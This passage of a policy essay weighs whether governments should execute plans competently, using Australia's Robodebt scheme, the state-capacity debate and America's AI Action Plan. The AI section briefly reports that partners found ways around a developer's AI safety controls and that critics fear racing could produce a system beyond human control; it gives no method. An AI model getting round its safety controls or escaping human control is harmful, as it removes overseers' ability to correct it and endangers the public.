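The scheme was quite effective as an operation. By late 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian legal magazine LSJ. But Robodebt counts against the idea that full execution exposes bad plans quickly enough to end them. The public was criticising it heavily by the end of that year, and the government kept it going for almost three more, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. If the money came in at an even pace, the government collected about A$500 million of the A$751 million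 after the heavy criticism had begun.

This was partly because few people could challenge their debts. The tribunal that heard appeals dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts, according to the University of Sydney (2023). Many of those affected were poor or ill, and people who receive an official demand may assume that the government has checked the amount.

Officials also hid the problem. In 2021 the Federal Court judge found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a "stuff-up" more likely than a conspiracy. The Royal Commission later had more evidence, and in its preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis. A large, public harm can therefore go uncorrected for years if the people who could stop it don't want to.

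Robodebt was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. It has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, or roughly A$3,800 each. He also thanked two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a loss that no refund can reverse.

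An agency that was better at sending notices and collecting money would have done more harm. But if competence includes checking whether averaging was lawful and asking for payslips before demanding money, a more competent agency might never have launched the scheme.

Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would help expose a bad plan sooner. Departments would have to include legal advice when they circulate proposals to ministers. The appeals body would publish decisions that raise important legal points, managers would have to respond to warnings from frontline staff, and independent experts could inspect the rules behind automated decisions. None of these changes requires officials to carry out plans less competently. An assessor can check for the same arrangements in any AI strategy that would automate public services.

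### The dispute over state capacity

These cases matter for a wider argument about whether governments should be more capable in general. The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, thinks the American government should be. In *State Capacity* (2021), Brink Lindsey defines state capacity as a government's ability to raise taxes, maintain order and provide public goods. He argues that it has declined in the United States since the 1960s, citing the Iraq War, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis and the Covid-19 pandemic.

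Lindsey blames both sides of politics. He argues that conservatives came to despise government itself and starved it of staff and money, while progressives gave citizens so many ways to challenge officials that they created a "vetocracy", in which too many people can block a decision. He accepts that government overreach is a real danger and that the American constitution was designed to make action difficult. But he thinks weak government is dangerous too, because voters lose faith in democracy when it fails to improve their lives.

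Libertarian critics distrust the concept of state capacity. The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib in 2024, called it a euphemism for state power. He pointed out that government spending in rich countries has risen from around 10% of GDP at the start of the twentieth century to more than 40%, which makes it odd to say that governments lack means. In his view, they seem powerless because they have promised contradictory favours to so many groups, and more power would encourage those groups to demand more.

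Another economist, Bryan Caplan, objects in *"State Capacity" is Sleight of Hand*, on his blog Bet On It, that the idea of state capacity is close to circular. Its supporters say that capacity isn't the size of government and that a bloated public sector doesn't count, which lets them credit every success to capacity and blame every disaster on the lack of it. Caplan accepts that rich countries tend to have well-run governments, but thinks good government may be a result of wealth or trust rather than their cause.

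The Iraq War is a good test of Caplan's complaint. Lindsey lists it as a failure of capacity, but someone who thinks the invasion was wrong in principle wouldn't want the government to get better at invading. But Lindsey's account of the failure starts with faulty intelligence, and a government with better intelligence might have decided not to invade. Whether more capacity would have helped depends on the kind of capacity, as it did with the Chinese grain quotas. Caplan's objection, like Williams's doubts about the term, is much weaker when "capacity" refers to a particular job.

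Some of the disagreement is about the probability *q* and the size of the possible harm. People who expect most government plans to be good will want officials to deliver more of them, while those who expect most to be bad, or a few to be catastrophic, will value the vetoes.

Lindsey's priorities for reform would affect these risks differently. He wants a stronger public health system, which could help a government learn sooner that a policy is failing. He also wants faster environmental reviews, which would speed up both good and bad projects and might remove a chance to discover which are bad. A review can waste years without finding anything useful, so this objection isn't decisive, but the case for cutting a review should include evidence about how often it has caught a serious mistake.

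### Whether officials should resist

An official who thinks a plan is harmful can sometimes reduce the harm by working slowly, losing files or quietly not enforcing a rule. The case for this is strongest when people are dying and nobody in power will listen. During the Chinese famine, the authorities eventually ignored some illegal trade in food and let peasants eat unripe crops from the fields, which Meng and colleagues say helped keep people alive until the next harvest. An official who had ignored the rules a year earlier would probably have saved lives.

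Frontline officials may also know things that ministers don't. An employee who reads a few dozen files can see that averaging produces false debts, while a minister sees only the expected savings. Australian public servants did a lot of harm by being too eager to please, and the Royal Commission's preface criticises how far they were prepared to go to oblige ministers looking for savings.

Linder and Peters give the main argument on the other side. They accept that lower officials often know more about local conditions, but deny that this entitles them to make policy, because governing is "about the use of legitimate authority". They quote a hypothetical example from the British researchers Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, in which a home secretary wants better relations between the police and young Black people, but openly racist police officers resist the policy. Few people would admire those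 officers' independence. An official who believes a plan is harmful may be wrong, and voters can't remove a civil servant for misjudging it.

Secret resistance can also do practical harm. Suppose officials quietly cut the execution of a bad plan from 100% to 70%, but their obstruction makes the evidence harder to interpret, so correction takes two years instead of one. If full execution causes 100 units of harm a year, as assumed earlier, the officials have raised the total harm from 100 units to 140. The minister may also draw the wrong conclusion and replace them with people who will do as they are told.

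Open resistance is usually better on both counts. An official can object in writing, ask for legal advice, refuse to do something unlawful, tell an auditor or ombudsman, or resign and explain why. The people in charge still make the decision, and the objection may help someone correct the mistake sooner. In the case of Robodebt, resisting conflicted less with legitimate authority than it seemed to, since a minister has no legitimate authority to collect debts that people don't owe.

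Objecting internally depends on having somebody to tell. If officials suppress legal advice and mislead investigators, an objection may achieve nothing and end the objector's career. Quiet obstruction is easier to defend when the harm is grave and irreversible, open channels have failed, and the official has good evidence rather than a different political opinion. Few disputes about an AI strategy will meet all three conditions, so an official who merely thinks a data centre subsidy is wasteful should say so and still pay it.

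### A plan to win a race

The White House based America's AI Action Plan on the judgement that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Whether it is good to carry out the plan competently depends partly on what would happen if the United States won.

The plan's premise, as the Wilson Center describes it, is that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and collect the economic and security benefits for decades. President Trump has called technological dominance a matter of national security. Supporters believe the alternative to an American victory is a Chinese victory, not a slower and safer world, and that an authoritarian government would then shape the technology everyone else depends on. If they are right, delivering the plan badly would itself be dangerous.

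Critics of racing doubt that winning this way would be worthwhile. A country that tries to finish first has a reason to cut back on testing, and might win by building a system it can't control. Its rival can see it speeding up and will probably do the same, so both may take more risks without either gaining a lasting lead. Some critics also worry that even a safe victory could give one government or a few companies more power than anyone should have.

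Both sides can cite recent events. In March 2026, according to people involved in the discussions, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the company's new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon". Supporters can argue that America should have such a weapon first. In June the administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the system after the company's partners reported ways around its safety controls. Critics can point out that a leading developer's controls had failed, though the restriction also suggests that a government committed to winning can still slow something down.

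The earlier formula helps show where supporters and critics disagree. Suppose the plan is worth +100 if its supporters are right and −300 if its critics are. If dropping it would change nothing, for a value of 0, full execution makes sense only if the supporters are more than 75% likely to be right. But supporters think that dropping the plan would let China win. If dropping it is therefore worth −100, full execution makes sense whenever the supporters are more than 50% likely to be right.

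Critics can object to the second calculation that China may be racing partly because the United States is, in which case slowing down would cost less than 100 and the threshold would rise back towards 75%. They can also argue that −300 greatly understates the harm of losing human control over AI. If that outcome were −9,900, and dropping the plan cost nothing, the supporters would need to be more than 99% likely to be right. These numbers are invented, and no assessor can measure the real ones. But they show that the two sides could agree about how likely the plan is to go wrong and still disagree about whether to carry it out, because they differ over what would happen without it or how bad the worst outcome is.

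An assessor can say something useful without settling this, because much of the plan would be worth doing on either view. Better tests of AI models would help both a government that wants to win the AI race and one that wants to know when to stop. So would stronger checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. The value of faster permits for data centres depends much more on whether the country should be building AI so quickly.

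The stronger DNA checks are among the measures the Wilson Center looked for and couldn't find. Older rules already require federally funded life-sciences researchers to buy from suppliers that commit to screening orders, but the White House also wanted tougher enforcement and a way for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. If the government builds the data centres and never finishes the safeguards, critics will have more reason to worry than if it had carried out the whole plan.

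The assessor can also ask what would make the White House change course. The White House could say in advance which test results or accidents would lead it to slow down, and give someone outside the programme the power to require an explanation if it didn't. Supporters of the race might resist this for fear of giving China an advantage. But if they are confident that the plan is sound, they should expect those conditions to be met rarely.
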